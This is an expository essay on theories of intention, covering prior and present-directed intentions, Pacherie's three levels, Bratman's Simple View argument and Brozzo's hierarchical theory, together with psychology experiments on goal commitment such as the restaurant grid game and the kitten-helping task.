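People do many things intentionally that they never planned. John Searle, an American philosopher, gives the example of someone who paces about a room while thinking of something else. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019) explain in *From Freedom From to Freedom To* that Searle thinks this person has no prior intention but does have an *intention in action*, which lasts as long as the action. Ana has both kinds of intention when she posts her letter. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, quotes Searle's view that the intention in action is usually much more determinate than the prior intention. It represents the arm as going up in a certain way and at a certain speed, which Ana didn't think about on Monday.

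Bonicalzi and Haggard doubt that any conscious intention guides the person who is pacing. Searle could reply that the intention in action needn't be conscious, but then it is unclear what shows that the person has one, other than that he is pacing and could stop. Bratman has a similar worry about someone who catches a ball that a friend throws without warning. He catches it intentionally, unlike his reflexive blink, but it isn't obvious that he has an intention to do anything. Perhaps he has a general intention to protect himself from flying objects, but Bratman leaves the question open.

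Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, gives the present-directed intention, which he calls *proximal*, a more specific role. According to Brozzo, Mele's proximal intention takes its content from the earlier plan, so it needn't be more detailed. When the time comes, it triggers what Mele calls "actional mechanisms", meaning whatever in the brain's motor system produces bodily movements, and sustains them until the action is complete. Ana's intention to post the letter did not trigger these mechanisms on Monday.

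The idea of a proximal intention, the intention at the time of acting, helps with an old problem about intentions that cause the right action in the wrong way. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a robber at a party means to spill his drink as a signal to start the robbery. When the moment comes, his plan makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and the drink spills. He intended to spill it, and it spilled because he intended to, but he didn't spill it intentionally. Nanay suggests that the robber's earlier intention caused the spill without going through an appropriate proximal intention.

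That can't be the whole answer. Suppose the robber does form the intention to tip his glass *now*, and forming it makes him shake. His proximal intention then causes the spill, but he still doesn't spill the drink intentionally, because the intention doesn't guide his movement. If he were tipping the glass on purpose, he would tilt it further if nothing came out and stop once the drink was on the floor.

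### Pacherie's three levels

Elisabeth Pacherie thinks that explaining how action is guided requires three levels of intention. In 2006 she called them future-directed, present-directed and motor intentions. In *The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie 2008), she calls the first two distal and proximal, following Mele, because the older names suggest that they differ only in time. On her view, a distal intention continues to control an action after the action has begun.

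A *distal intention* describes a type of action using concepts that a person can also use to reason about her other plans. It leaves many details open, so Ana has to trust herself to fill them in on Thursday. It usually doesn't depend on a person's surroundings when she forms it, but it can. For example, if someone puts a plate of chocolate cake on Pacherie's desk, she may intend to eat *this* cake as soon as she has finished a section.

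A *proximal intention* fits the plan to the situation by combining what the person planned with what she now perceives and what she remembers about the movements she can make. Pacherie describes deciding to act on a plan to go to the hairdresser. A few days earlier she didn't know where she would be when the time came, and now she has to think about taking this bus, getting off at that stop and pushing this door.

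A *motor intention* turns this into the details of movement. The brain extracts visual information about the properties of objects that matter for handling them, and uses it to specify the movement. This happens too quickly for conscious thought. Pacherie says motor intentions work in a "neurological micro-present", which only partly overlaps with the present that people consciously experience.

Here is how the levels might apply to Ana, with an example of how each could fail:

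| Level | Input | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | Her reasons, her beliefs and her other plans | A plan in general terms, to post the letter on Thursday | She forgets the plan, or it conflicts with another one |
| Proximal | The plan, what she sees and hears, and what she knows she can do | An intention to put this letter in that slot now | She takes the electricity bill out of her bag and posts that |
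| Motor | Her perception of the letter and the slot | The reach, grip and speed of her hand | The envelope catches on the edge of the slot |

Each failure can happen while the other levels work perfectly. Ana can post the electricity bill with great dexterity, or fumble the right letter.

Pacherie also distinguishes two kinds of control during action, which she takes from Filip Buekens and colleagues. *Tracking control* is monitoring whether the action is succeeding and adjusting it. *Collateral control* is watching for side effects. For example, if Pacherie means to surprise a friend by arriving on time for once, but traffic is so bad that she could do so only by speeding through crowded streets, she may save the surprise for another day. In 2006 she assigned both kinds of control to proximal intentions. By 2008 she assigned them to distal intentions too, where they concern the overall goal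 and the person's values, while at the proximal level they concern the immediate goal and the situation as the person perceives it.

The faster an action is, the less a proximal intention can control it. A tennis player has very little time to decide how to return a serve, and a pianist can't slow down in a fast passage to think about her fingers. Pacherie concludes that a proximal intention can control only the aspects of an action that are no faster than conscious thought. Posting a letter is slow enough for Ana to notice that she is holding the wrong envelope, but the small corrections as her hand approaches the slot are probably too fast for her proximal intention to control.

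### From concepts to movements

Ana's plan contains concepts such as *letter*, *lease* and *Thursday*, while her motor system uses what psychologists call *motor representations*, which involve quantities such as the path of her arm and the width of her grip. Nobody can reason from "I'm going to post the letter" to the angle of an elbow. Yet the movement has to match the plan, because even a perfectly executed movement would be no use to Ana if it tore up the envelope. Bonicalzi and Haggard say that a complete causal theory of action has to explain how plans and motor representations fit together.

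Pacherie answers that the content changes in stages, from a description, to thoughts about this slot and that letter, to motor information. The middle stage explains how a plan made in a kitchen on Monday comes to concern one particular slot. But Ana perceives the slot and thinks about it, and she doesn't think in motor representations, so the format still changes somewhere between the proximal and motor levels. This matters for the whole model, which Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) revisit in *Intentions*, because the model is meant to connect philosophical work on intentions to experimental work on motor control.

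Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* that one can't avoid the problem by treating motor representations as merely making action possible, as a blood supply does, or as simply more intentions. The blood supply to Ana's arm doesn't represent anything, whereas her motor representations, like her intentions, help to explain why her movements serve a purpose. On the other side, Brozzo argues in *Motor Intentions* that only some of Pacherie's motor intentions satisfy the constraints that intentions should meet, but that these are still as detailed as some motor representations.

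Another possibility is that a person can think about a movement without describing it. Ana might intend to push the letter in *like this*, where "this" refers to a movement she knows how to make. Her intention would then get its detail from her motor representation of that movement. This seems plausible for practised movements, but it doesn't explain how "this", or the thought it expresses, picks out the right motor representation.

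### Bratman's video game

If Ana posts the letter intentionally, it seems obvious that she intends to post it. Bratman calls the general claim the *Simple View*: to do something intentionally, a person must intend to do that very thing. He rejects it. His argument relies on strong consistency, the requirement that all of a person's intentions could be carried out together if her beliefs are true. It goes through three versions of a video game:

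1. Bratman is guiding a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intends to hit it, which is fine so far, because doubting that he will succeed doesn't make his intention inconsistent with his beliefs.
2. He plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intends to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must intend to hit that as well.
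3. He now knows that the games are linked. If both targets are about to be hit, the machines shut down, so he can hit either target but not both. There is a reward for hitting either one. He plays both games anyway and hits target 1, in the same skilful way as before.

Playing both linked games can be sensible. Suppose a player has a 30 per cent chance of hitting each target, and that his success with one hand doesn't affect the other. Playing both games instead of one raises his chance of the reward from 30 to 42 per cent, the chance of hitting exactly one target, though it also brings a 9 per cent chance of hitting both and shutting down the machines.

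In the third version he still hits target 1 intentionally. If the Simple View is true, he intends to hit target 1, and by symmetry he intends to hit target 2. But he knows he can't hit both targets, so these intentions aren't strongly consistent, and having both would be irrational. Since he isn't being irrational, Bratman concludes that he has neither intention and that the Simple View is false.

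A defender of the Simple View could say that the consistency requirement applies only to future-directed intentions. Bratman replies that his intentions about the games might be part of a plan for the day, and would remain part of it when he starts playing. He adds that people don't hold beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future.

In the linked games, he watches each target separately and adjusts each hand to what he sees. He stops trying to hit target 1 when he sees that he has hit it, so it would be odd to deny that he hit it intentionally. If he had instead fired a single shot at two targets standing close together, it would be right to say that he intended only to hit *one of the targets*, and that this was what he did intentionally.

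Bratman suggests that the agent may intend to *try* to hit target 1 and to try to hit target 2, since he can try to do both. Bratman says that hitting target 1 is in the *motivational potential* of this intention, meaning that the agent can hit it intentionally in the course of carrying the intention out. Roughly, he hits the target intentionally if he wants to hit it, intends to try for that reason, and then hits it in the way he was trying to, through his own skill.

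Bratman extends the idea beyond unusual games by imagining that he runs a marathon in trainers that are a family heirloom and notices that he is wearing them down. He may be wearing them down intentionally, but he doesn't intend to, because he gives no thought to how to do it, whereas he does think about how to get to the track by nine. If this is right, a present-directed intention needn't match every description under which the person acts intentionally.

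The main reply comes from the philosopher Hugh McCann, who objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Bratman multiplies states that are very like intentions. In his 1987 book, Bratman admits that a player moves the controls "with the intention" of hitting target 1, but says that the phrase is ambiguous and here means only that the player has a "guiding desire" to hit it. A guiding desire looks like an intention under another name. Bratman's account also separates acting with an intention from having one, which a theory of intention was supposed to connect. One can avoid these problems by identifying intentions with guiding desires and treating consistency as a requirement that other considerations can outweigh. The player would then reasonably intend to hit both targets, despite the inconsistency. Other philosophers say that he partly intends to hit each, as a person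 can partly believe something.

Bratman had already considered whether the reward might justify inconsistent intentions. He replied that the player doesn't need them, since trying to hit each target is enough to get the best chance of the reward. The player's other plans also support Bratman. If the player had settled on hitting target 1, he would promise his niece the prize from machine 1 and give up on machine 2 as incompatible with his plans, but he won't do either. McCann's objection is stronger when we consider the player's left hand. Something in him is directed at target 1 and steers the missile towards it, and an intention merely to try doesn't explain this until we say what he is trying to do. The example therefore raises a difficulty for Bratman's claim that a future-directed intention becomes the present-directed intention that guides the action. In the linked games, the state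 that fits into the player's plans and the state that steers his hand seem to have different objects.

### Brozzo's case against two kinds

Brozzo imagines a person at a meeting who resolves to vote for a motion and raises a hand when the time comes. According to what she calls *Dual Theories*, this person has an intention to vote in favour and then, just before the hand goes up, a second intention of a different kind, which starts and sustains the movement. She argues that the idea of a separate, present-directed kind of intention is either superfluous or ambiguous.

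Brozzo starts with theories like Mele's, on which the two intentions have the same content. The voter might say "I intend to raise my arm in ten minutes", and ten minutes later "I intend to raise my arm now". Brozzo argues that these can express a single intention, just as "today is a beautiful day", said on Monday, and "yesterday was a beautiful day", said on Tuesday, can express a single thought. As long as the voter keeps track of time, realising that the moment has come gives the intention the force to start the movement. Brozzo compares this with wanting to go to an appointment and believing it is at three. The desire gets a person out of her chair only when three o'clock approaches, but nobody says she then acquires a special "desire in action".

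Other theories say that the later intention has more detailed content. Brozzo considers these theories using an example from Brian O'Shaughnessy, in which a swimmer decides on Monday to swim the English Channel at six on Tuesday morning. Her intention can't expire when she dives in, because if it vanished halfway across, she would have no reason to go on. So Monday's intention sustains the swimming to the end, even if she also has a more detailed intention.

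The more detailed intention also has a planning function. If the swimmer intends to do the breaststroke, the choice of stroke is settled unless she finds that she is tiring too quickly and has to reconsider. Her intention also leads her to form further intentions about her arms and rules out others that wouldn't fit. Brozzo concludes that both intentions function in planning and in carrying out the action, so their functions give no reason to sort them into two kinds.

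The term "present-directed intention" is said to be ambiguous because philosophers describe such intentions by their timing, function and content, as if an intention with one of these features always had the others. But people can add detail to a plan at any time, and repeatedly. Someone swimming the Channel might decide to go round an obstacle, and then decide to use the breaststroke to do it. The intention to go round the obstacle is more detailed than the intention to swim the Channel but less detailed than the intention to go round using the breaststroke, so we can't tell from its level of detail whether it is present-directed.

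An intention does not need much detail to start an action. In a case of Mele's, a woman, Wilma, sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and starts running to save him before she has worked out how. In Brozzo's version, Wilma leaves the house to buy groceries without having chosen a shop or a route, and without thinking of any particular object. An intention formed well in advance can also concern a particular object, as when someone intends to drink *that* cup of tea when she has finished editing.

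Brozzo proposes a *Hierarchical Theory*, with many intentions of one kind. The intention to do *a* lies above the intention to do *b* if and only if one can do *a* by doing *b*. A guest who wants a drink may intend, from top to bottom, to have something to drink, to drink champagne and to take a glass from a passing tray. The higher intentions motivate the lower ones and limit them, since eating a canapé, for example, is not a way to have a drink. Any of these intentions can start the action if the guest has it just before she begins, and can sustain the action if she keeps the intention until the end.

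She still counts them as separate intentions because they involve different commitments. Someone who intends to go to a concert, and to go by horse-drawn carriage, will take a taxi if the carriage doesn't come. A fussier person, who intends only to go by carriage, will stay at home.

The argument against using detail to define present-directed intentions is convincing. It also counts against Searle's remark about the speed of the arm, at least as a way of telling the two kinds of intention apart. Her account of what starts the action is less developed. She says that realising the time has come makes the intention *apt* to start it, but does not say exactly how.

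### Thompson's view that intending is already acting

Thompson agrees that Ana needn't acquire a new state of mind at the postbox, but his reason is more radical. He thinks she has been on the way to posting the letter ever since she decided to. Richard Moran and Martin Stone have defended a similar position, which builds on Anscombe. She denied that there is a sharp line between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it" when someone gives them as answers to "Why?"

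Besides the way people talk about future plans in the present tense, there are two main arguments for the view that intending to do something is being on the way to doing it. The first is that people always intend *to do* something. If intending were an attitude to a proposition, like believing, Ana should easily be able to restate "I intend to go home" with a "that" clause. But "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that she doesn't care whether she goes or someone carries her. If intending is being on the way to doing something, that would explain why its object is an action.

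The other argument concerns explanation. If someone asks why Ana is turning into Mill Street, one can answer "because she's posting a letter" or "because she intends to post a letter", and the first answer seems to imply the second. Either answer can also explain why she *intends* to turn into Mill Street. On Thompson's view, all of these explanations are of the same sort, since each relates one action in progress to another.

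The most obvious objection to Thompson's theory is pure intending, in which someone intends to act but has done nothing toward it yet, as with a plan to blink at three tomorrow. Even someone who has prepared may not have begun, since buying flour and eggs isn't yet baking a cake. Thompson can answer that an action may be in progress so slightly that it would be odd to mention it. This answer saves the theory but makes it hard to tell what would count against it.

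The walker who has taken a wrong turn is a harder case for the theory. If she is no longer on her way to walking home by the shortest route, she intends to do something she is not on the way to doing, and the theory is false. If she is still on her way to doing so, her case differs from that of the man hit by a car as he crosses the road, since he could have reached the other side. Only what she has in mind connects her steps with the shortest route, and that is hard to describe without mentioning her intention.

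The argument about explanation has the same weakness. People also explain actions by facts and by beliefs. For example, Ana is hurrying because the last collection is at half past six, and because she believes that it is. Anyone who wants to unify explanations has to include these too, and beliefs are states of mind. The encyclopedia adds that someone who takes intentions to be states of mind can still explain why their objects are actions. An intention guides what it represents, so it has to represent something a person can carry out.

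### What a defender of two kinds can say

If Brozzo is right, Bratman has to give up very little, since he already says that a future-directed intention *becomes* a present-directed one. Brozzo allows philosophers to give different names to the earlier and later parts of a single intention. Similarly, Ana can be a tenant in May and a former tenant in June while remaining the same person, and the two terms still mark a difference that matters to her landlord.

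Mele and Pacherie need more than this. Pacherie can accept the Channel swimmer example, since by 2008 she also criticises the assumption that the earlier intention has no further role once the later one is in place. She can still distinguish her levels of intention by what they control. The swimmer's intention to cross the Channel bears on whether the whole effort is still worthwhile, while her intention to go round the obstacle bears on what is in front of her. Brozzo could describe these as higher and lower places in a hierarchy. But the fast corrections to the swimmer's stroke seem to differ in more than their place in the hierarchy, because she doesn't make them by thinking.

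A defender of proximal intentions can also point to someone who gets stuck. Suppose Ana stands at the postbox at six, letter in hand. She knows the time, hasn't changed her mind, and would say, if asked, that she is going to post the letter. For half a minute she doesn't move. On a Dual Theory, she still has her intention from Monday but hasn't yet formed the intention to post the letter now. Brozzo can say that her intention is apt to start the action and that something is holding it back. Even if so, something has to change before her arm moves, and that change can't be realising that it is six o'clock, because she realised that half a minute ago. This suggests that a theory with one kind of intention still needs an account of the step that Mele assigns to the proximal intention, though it doesn't prove that the change is the arrival of a second kind.

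### Experiments on immediate and delayed intentions

Psychologists have looked for a difference between acting on an intention at once and acting on it later. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they liked, and recorded electrical activity in the brain. As Bonicalzi and Haggard report, a slow build-up known as the readiness potential began about half a second to a second before spontaneous movements, and 1.5 seconds or more before planned ones. But Aaron Schurger and colleagues have argued that this build-up may come from averaging random fluctuations rather than from preparation, so the difference in timing may not reflect two kinds of intention.

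In *The time between intention and action affects the experience of action*, Vinding, Jensen and Overgaard (2015) studied the time at which people think they acted, using an effect called *intentional binding*. When people press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the press as later and the tone as earlier than if each had happened alone, so the two seem closer together. Many researchers use the size of this effect as an indirect measure of the sense of control over an action.

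Participants watched a dot going round a clock face while letters appeared in the middle, one per second. In the immediate condition, they pressed a key as soon as they intended to. In the delayed condition, they noted which letter was showing when they formed the intention, and pressed the key when that letter came up again one, three or five seconds later. In some blocks, a tone sounded a quarter of a second after the press. Afterwards, participants reported where the dot had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone.

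The researchers reasoned that if a delayed intention is just an immediate one stretched over time, the effect should grow steadily with the delay. If the two are different kinds, there should be a jump between no delay and any delay, and then no further change. Fifteen people judged the time of the press. An error in recording the tones spoiled that part of the experiment, so twelve new people judged the tones. The average results, in milliseconds, were as follows:

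| Delay | Judged time of press, no tone | Judged time of press, with tone | Shift of tone towards press |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 late | 58.5 late | 123.5 |
| 1 second | 0.5 late | 3.6 late | 157.1 |
| 3 seconds | 6.8 early | 10.1 late | 169.3 |
| 5 seconds | 9.1 early | 19.9 late | 164.5 |

People judged their presses to be earlier after any delay than after none, and the length of the delay made no significant difference. The judged times of the tones shifted more after three- and five-second delays than after none, though the difference for one second wasn't statistically significant. Again the delays didn't differ reliably from one another. Vinding and colleagues take this to favour a difference in kind. The binding effect for the press itself fits neither prediction. It was 23 milliseconds with no delay, 3.1 after one second, 16.8 after three and 29 after five.

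Even the clear jump is compatible with both Brozzo's view and her opponents'. On a Dual Theory, participants in the delayed condition also had a present-directed intention when they finally pressed the key. The experiment therefore compares present-directed intentions that came from an earlier intention with those that didn't. Brozzo can instead say that it compares an intention held for a few seconds with one just formed. Holding an intention might change how an action feels without changing what kind of intention it is.

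There are also more ordinary explanations. In the delayed condition, participants had to remember a letter. The researchers argue that this should have weakened the binding effect, because a memory load reduces people's sense of control, yet the effect on the tone grew. But the returning letter showed participants exactly when to press, a signal they didn't have in the immediate condition. Reacting to a visible event could have shifted their estimates, whatever sort of intention they had. Bonicalzi and Haggard also note that similar binding can occur when one event physically causes another and nobody intends anything, so it is uncertain how much the effect reveals about intentions.

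## Experiments on commitment in human choice

Ana posted her letter, but that alone doesn't show that her intention made any difference. She had wanted all week to keep her flat, so someone with the same desires and beliefs but no intentions might have posted it too. To test whether intentions affect action independently of desires and beliefs, experimenters need cases in which a person's current preferences favour something else, or nothing in particular. They can then see whether her earlier choice still affects what she does.

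### A game with two restaurants

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, built such cases into a computer game. Players used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants, which were equally good and usually equally far away. The researchers instructed them to get there quickly in the fewest steps, offered a bonus for doing so, and didn't mention intentions or commitment. They also designed the game so that sticking to a choice could require extra steps. If players stuck to one anyway, it would be hard to attribute this to the demands of the task.

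The researchers compared the players with a computer model that has desires but no intentions. The model treats the game as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way of describing a task with many steps. The description lists the possible situations (here, mainly where the figure is), the moves available in each, where each move is likely to lead, and the rewards and costs. The model uses this to calculate the long-run reward to expect from each move, and usually makes the move with the highest, with some random errors because people make them too. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the move. So if the figure is midway between the restaurants, the model is equally likely to go to either, even if it was heading for one of them a moment ago.

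In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds. They knew that the figure had a 10 per cent chance of drifting to a nearby square at each step. In the last round, the researchers rigged the drift so that when a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the figure went one square in the opposite direction instead. If the restaurants had been equally near before that move, the one the player had chosen was now two steps further away than the other. Even so, 35 of the 50 players went to it, while the model did so in none of 50 simulated games. Cheng and colleagues call this *goal perseverance*. No player reported noticing anything odd about the last round.

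Some random drifts in earlier rounds had similar effects. When a drift left the restaurants equally far away, players went to their original choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the model did so half the time. When a drift left the original choice further away, players still went there in 12 of 14 cases, while the model did so in none of 10.

The second experiment tested for *self-binding*, which Cheng and colleagues name after Ulysses and his mast. Barriers on the grid created a crossroads with two equally short routes. One led to only one restaurant, and the other left both reachable. The model took each route about equally often. The 20 human players took the route to a single restaurant 65 per cent of the time when they reached the crossroads after two steps, 86 per cent after four and 80 per cent after six.

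The researchers repeated this online with 61 people. Among those who had the same kind of choice, 64 per cent took the route to a single restaurant when they reached the crossroads after four steps. When they started at the crossroads, only 34 per cent did, as if they wanted to keep their options open until they had decided. The other participants saw the same barriers, but with the restaurants moved slightly so that each route led to both. They showed no clear preference for either route, so the layout of the barriers can't explain the result.

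The third experiment looked for *temporal leap*, meaning commitment to a later goal before reaching the first. Twenty people moved a figure around the screen to eat dots, as in Pac-Man. There were always two dots, and whenever a player ate one, a new one appeared elsewhere. Someone who had already planned to eat the remaining dot next should tend to prefer it to a new dot at the same distance. When the distances were equal, players chose the old dot about 57 per cent of the time, and they started towards it about a twentieth of a second sooner than towards a new one. They chose an old dot that was five steps further away than the new one in 17 per cent of trials, but a new dot that was five steps further away than the old one in only 4 per cent.

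This experiment is the most like Ana's week, since she planned to post the letter before she had bought the stamp. It is also the easiest to explain in another way. The old dot had been on the screen for a while, and players needed a moment to notice the new one, which could explain the difference in speed and perhaps some of the preference.

### Playing in company

*Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, a 2025 follow-up by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, repeated the rigged drift in four settings, with 50 people in each. In the second setting, participants thought they were playing beside another person, but the Markov model generated the other figure's moves. In the fourth, someone sat behind the player and read a book. The effect sizes compare each group with the people who played alone. Cramér's φ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the setting was associated with perseverance,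 and *d* compares the number of extra steps.

| Setting | Went to the original restaurant | Extra steps in the last round | φ for perseverance | *d* for extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% | 1.24 | – | – |
| Beside an AI player | 88% | 1.88 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Beside a human player | 92% | 2.48 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| With someone else in the room | 86% | 1.88 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

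The 56 per cent in the first row is lower than the 70 per cent in the original experiment, but chance could explain a difference of that size between two groups of 50. The differences between playing alone and playing in company are larger, but they come from separate experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Players also avoided the restaurant that the other figure was heading for, although the researchers had told them that both could go to the same one. They ended up at a different restaurant from the AI player in 70 per cent of rounds, and from another human player in 66 per cent. When a person and the AI player revealed the same destination at the same moment, the person kept to it only 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent when one of them had revealed a destination first. So players could give up a choice when they saw a reason to,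 even an imaginary conflict.

Cheng and colleagues think that people commit themselves partly because it makes them predictable to others, and that they carry this habit over into tasks they do alone. This resembles Bratman's point that settled plans help people coordinate. But the other person in the room was reading and had no need to predict what the participant would do. At most, the experiment suggests that having someone else present strengthens a general tendency to stick to one's choices.

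The group had already tried to build this idea into a model in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The simulated player starts by pursuing both rewards, while the program repeatedly calculates which restaurant an imagined observer would think the player was heading for. Once one restaurant looks sufficiently more likely, the program usually commits to it, ignores the reward for the other, and adds a reward for moves that make the destination obvious. The model reproduced both self-binding and perseverance. Its close fit to human choices at the five crossroads distances is unsurprising, because the researchers had adjusted two of its settings to match those choices. The same settings also produced perseverance in 90 per cent of cases, which is more impressive.

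### Choosing a goal before knowing its cost

In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) used a simpler task in which changing one's mind should take almost no effort. Adults read, for example, about some hungry kittens and some lost kittens, and decided which to help. After choosing, they learned that helping the kittens they had chosen would take 20 mouse clicks, while helping the others would take five. They could still switch. Over four stories, they chose the harder task 2.89 times on average, compared with 1.14 times for people who knew how many clicks each task took before choosing.

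Chu and Schulz suggest that adopting a goal is immediately rewarding because people then know what to think about and what to do next. In a second experiment, each participant read four stories. In two of them, participants learned after choosing that the characters they had chosen had already received help. This made them less likely to persist, though many still did. They chose the harder task an average of 0.85 times across those two stories, compared with 1.41 times across the two in which the characters still needed help.

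Prior preference could explain much of the effect in the first experiment. Someone who chooses the lost kittens may care more about them, perhaps enough to click 15 more times. When people chose before learning the costs, the harder task always went with the goal they had chosen, and they accepted it 72 per cent of the time. When they knew the costs first, the harder task would have gone with their favourite only about half the time, and they chose it in 28.5 per cent of the stories. If they chose it only when it went with their favourite, they accepted the extra work for their favourite about 57 per cent of the time, which is much closer to 72 per cent. The restaurant game is better in this respect because its two restaurants are identical.

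Chu and Schulz found a similar pattern in children aged four to six, who had to copy an easier or a harder drawing to help the characters. Committing to a later goal seems to develop more slowly. *The development of commitment* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies with 50 children in Hangzhou, in which six-year-olds committed themselves to partial plans (*d* = 0.51) but five-year-olds didn't. Children who made more use of *proactive control*, preparing their attention in advance instead of reacting when something happens, also showed more commitment (correlation 0.40).

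These results are compatible, since a child may be able to keep to a goal she has just chosen at an age when she can't yet hold a second goal in reserve. The correlation suggests that keeping to a plan takes some mental control, but it doesn't show that attention produces commitment, and the sample was small.

### Replanning, momentum and sunk costs

Goal perseverance shows that people's earlier choices affect what they do next. The Markov model cannot represent an earlier choice, so almost any lasting effect of one would distinguish people from the model. To conclude that the effect comes from an intention, one has to rule out other explanations.

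Players may not have wanted the trouble of replanning. Cheng and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that it explains everything, since planning a route across an empty grid is easy. Even so, replanning might take more effort than the two key presses it would save, so the drift could be one of Bratman's "not-worth-it" cases, in which the effort of rethinking outweighs the gain. That would support the planning theory.

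The effort of replanning explains self-binding less well. A route that leads to only one restaurant leaves players less to think about, but they first have to work out which route that is. Picking either route at random would take even less effort. It also isn't clear why having someone reading in the room would make replanning harder, unless that person is distracting.

Players might also persevere because of momentum. Someone who has just pressed the right arrow and drifted left can get back on course by pressing the right arrow again, so the game doesn't rule this explanation out. A better test would pause the game for a few seconds after the drift, or rotate the map so that returning to the original restaurant required a different key.

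In a study published in 2021, Anne Löffler, Patrick Haggard and colleagues asked people to decide what colour to paint a cloud of moving dots. Participants then moved to a target that matched both their chosen colour and the direction in which the dots were moving. On the way, they sometimes changed their minds about the direction, and sometimes about the colour as well. People with stronger intentions changed the colour less often, as did people who needed to move less to keep it. This suggests that physical effort can lead people to abandon an intention, so a full explanation of goal perseverance may need to include both the strength of the intention and the effort of carrying it out.

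Momentum can't explain why people in Chu and Schulz's task kept to a goal before they had started to move. It also doesn't easily explain the preference for the old dot, since players had just been heading for a different one.

The third possibility is *sunk-cost bias*, the tendency to continue something because one has already spent time, money or effort on it. Until a player in the restaurant game revealed a preference, each step had brought her equally close to both restaurants, so she had put very little effort into reaching one rather than the other. But perseverance was stronger in players who took longer to reveal their choice. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to longer deliberation, though these players had also taken more steps, which they may have come to associate with one restaurant. Sunk costs explain the other results poorly, because Chu and Schulz's participants chose whether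 to switch before doing any work, and players who preferred the old dot had just passed it over for another.

Each of these alternatives explains some of the results, but none explains them all. Self-binding is the best evidence for a state that does more than keep a person moving toward a goal, because it affects her choice between two routes that both lead there.

Commitment made people perform worse in these games. They took unnecessary steps or made unnecessary clicks, and in the restaurant game they took more unnecessary steps when they had company. The experiments therefore don't show that it is rational to keep an intention. Someone who agrees with Tenenbaum that intentions tend to last, but that nothing requires us to keep them, can accept every result. The habit of keeping intentions may benefit people outside the games, as Bratman's two-tier account suggests, but a game that lasts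 a few minutes can't measure that.

### Whether values are enough

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Chandra Sripada defends *valuationism*, a rival to the planning theory. According to *Beyond Deliberation*, a short 2026 conference paper, he holds that people act on values they consult at each choice, and that intentions explain little. On Thursday, on this view, Ana would compare the value she then puts on posting the letter with the value she puts on going straight home. Monday's decision would matter only if it had changed one of these values, for example because she had told her landlord to expect the letter.

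A valuationist could explain goal perseverance by saying that a restaurant becomes more valuable to a player once she has chosen it. For most players, this bonus would have to be worth more than two steps. In the dot game, it would be worth slightly less than one step. Cheng and colleagues fitted a curve to the results in which the log-odds of choosing the old dot were 0.47 + 0.56*x*, where *x* is how many steps nearer the old dot was. The log-odds are zero when *x* is about −0.84, so a typical player was indifferent when the old dot was about 0.84 steps further away.

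These figures describe the behaviour but don't explain why the bonus exists. A value that appears when someone picks one of two identical restaurants, and then makes her keep going there, is hard to distinguish from an intention. The bonus also doesn't explain self-binding, because it gives a player no reason to avoid an equally short route that also leads to the other restaurant. A valuationist has to add that players value putting the alternative out of reach. The 2022 model similarly rewards moves that make the destination obvious. But after commitment it also leaves out the reward for the other restaurant, which is much closer to Bratman's filter of admissibility.

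In 2024 the neuroscientist Eleanor Holton and colleagues studied people who had to choose repeatedly between continuing towards a goal and giving up their progress for a better alternative. While pursuing a goal, participants became less sensitive to how good the alternatives were, but they still responded to changes in the goal itself. In a separate task, those who persisted most also paid more attention to things related to their goal.

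Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people compare values, predicted both persistence and this selective attention. Patients with damage there gave up goals more readily and did better at the task. The selective attention looks like a filter, but a valuationist can say that attention changes how much weight each value gets, and that no separate state of intention is needed.

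Cheng and colleagues also cite work by Sneha Aenugu and John O'Doherty (2025), who found that people tend to judge a goal by the progress they have already made instead of recalculating what each option would bring. This saves effort, as intentions are supposed to, but it does so by basing the goal's value on the past. It resembles sunk-cost bias, which may therefore be partly a by-product of a useful shortcut.

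### Intentions that fade

Both theories have trouble explaining what happens to an intention while the person who holds it isn't thinking about it. *Beyond Deliberation* describes a woman who decides on a career that she thinks will suit her. For months she doesn't reconsider the plan or learn anything decisive. When she next thinks about it, it no longer motivates her as it did. She remembers her disappointments more vividly, and the future she imagined seems less attractive.

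The paper proposes that memory has changed her intention in the meantime. People have to store an intention until they can act on it, and three processes may alter it in storage:

- The brain may replay past experiences during rest and update the value of the goal.
- The feelings attached to the memory may change, so that the plan comes to mind less easily or attracts her less.
- The memory may lose detail and become more general, so that a plan to take a particular job becomes a plan for a certain kind of career.

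None of these is deliberation, because the woman doesn't weigh reasons or reach a conclusion. The paper suggests that she starts to deliberate only when the changes are large enough to produce a signal, such as a feeling of unease or a conflict with another plan.

*Beyond Deliberation* distinguishes changes in an intention from changes around it. The woman's intention is intact if she remembers her reasons less fondly but would still take the next step and turn down incompatible offers, whereas it has changed if the plan has lost some of its control over what she does or considers. This distinction is clear enough in principle but may be hard to apply to someone who is only a little less eager than before.

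This loss of force differs from the plasticity that Makowski recommends, because no change in circumstances calls for it. The defences that Bratman describes don't prevent it, because the habits that can stop Ana from reopening the question of the lease can't keep her decision vivid. Under Broome's requirement, she would be irrational if her intention disappeared without a cancelling event. If ordinary memory weakens intentions all the time, either this irrationality is very common or the requirement is too strict.

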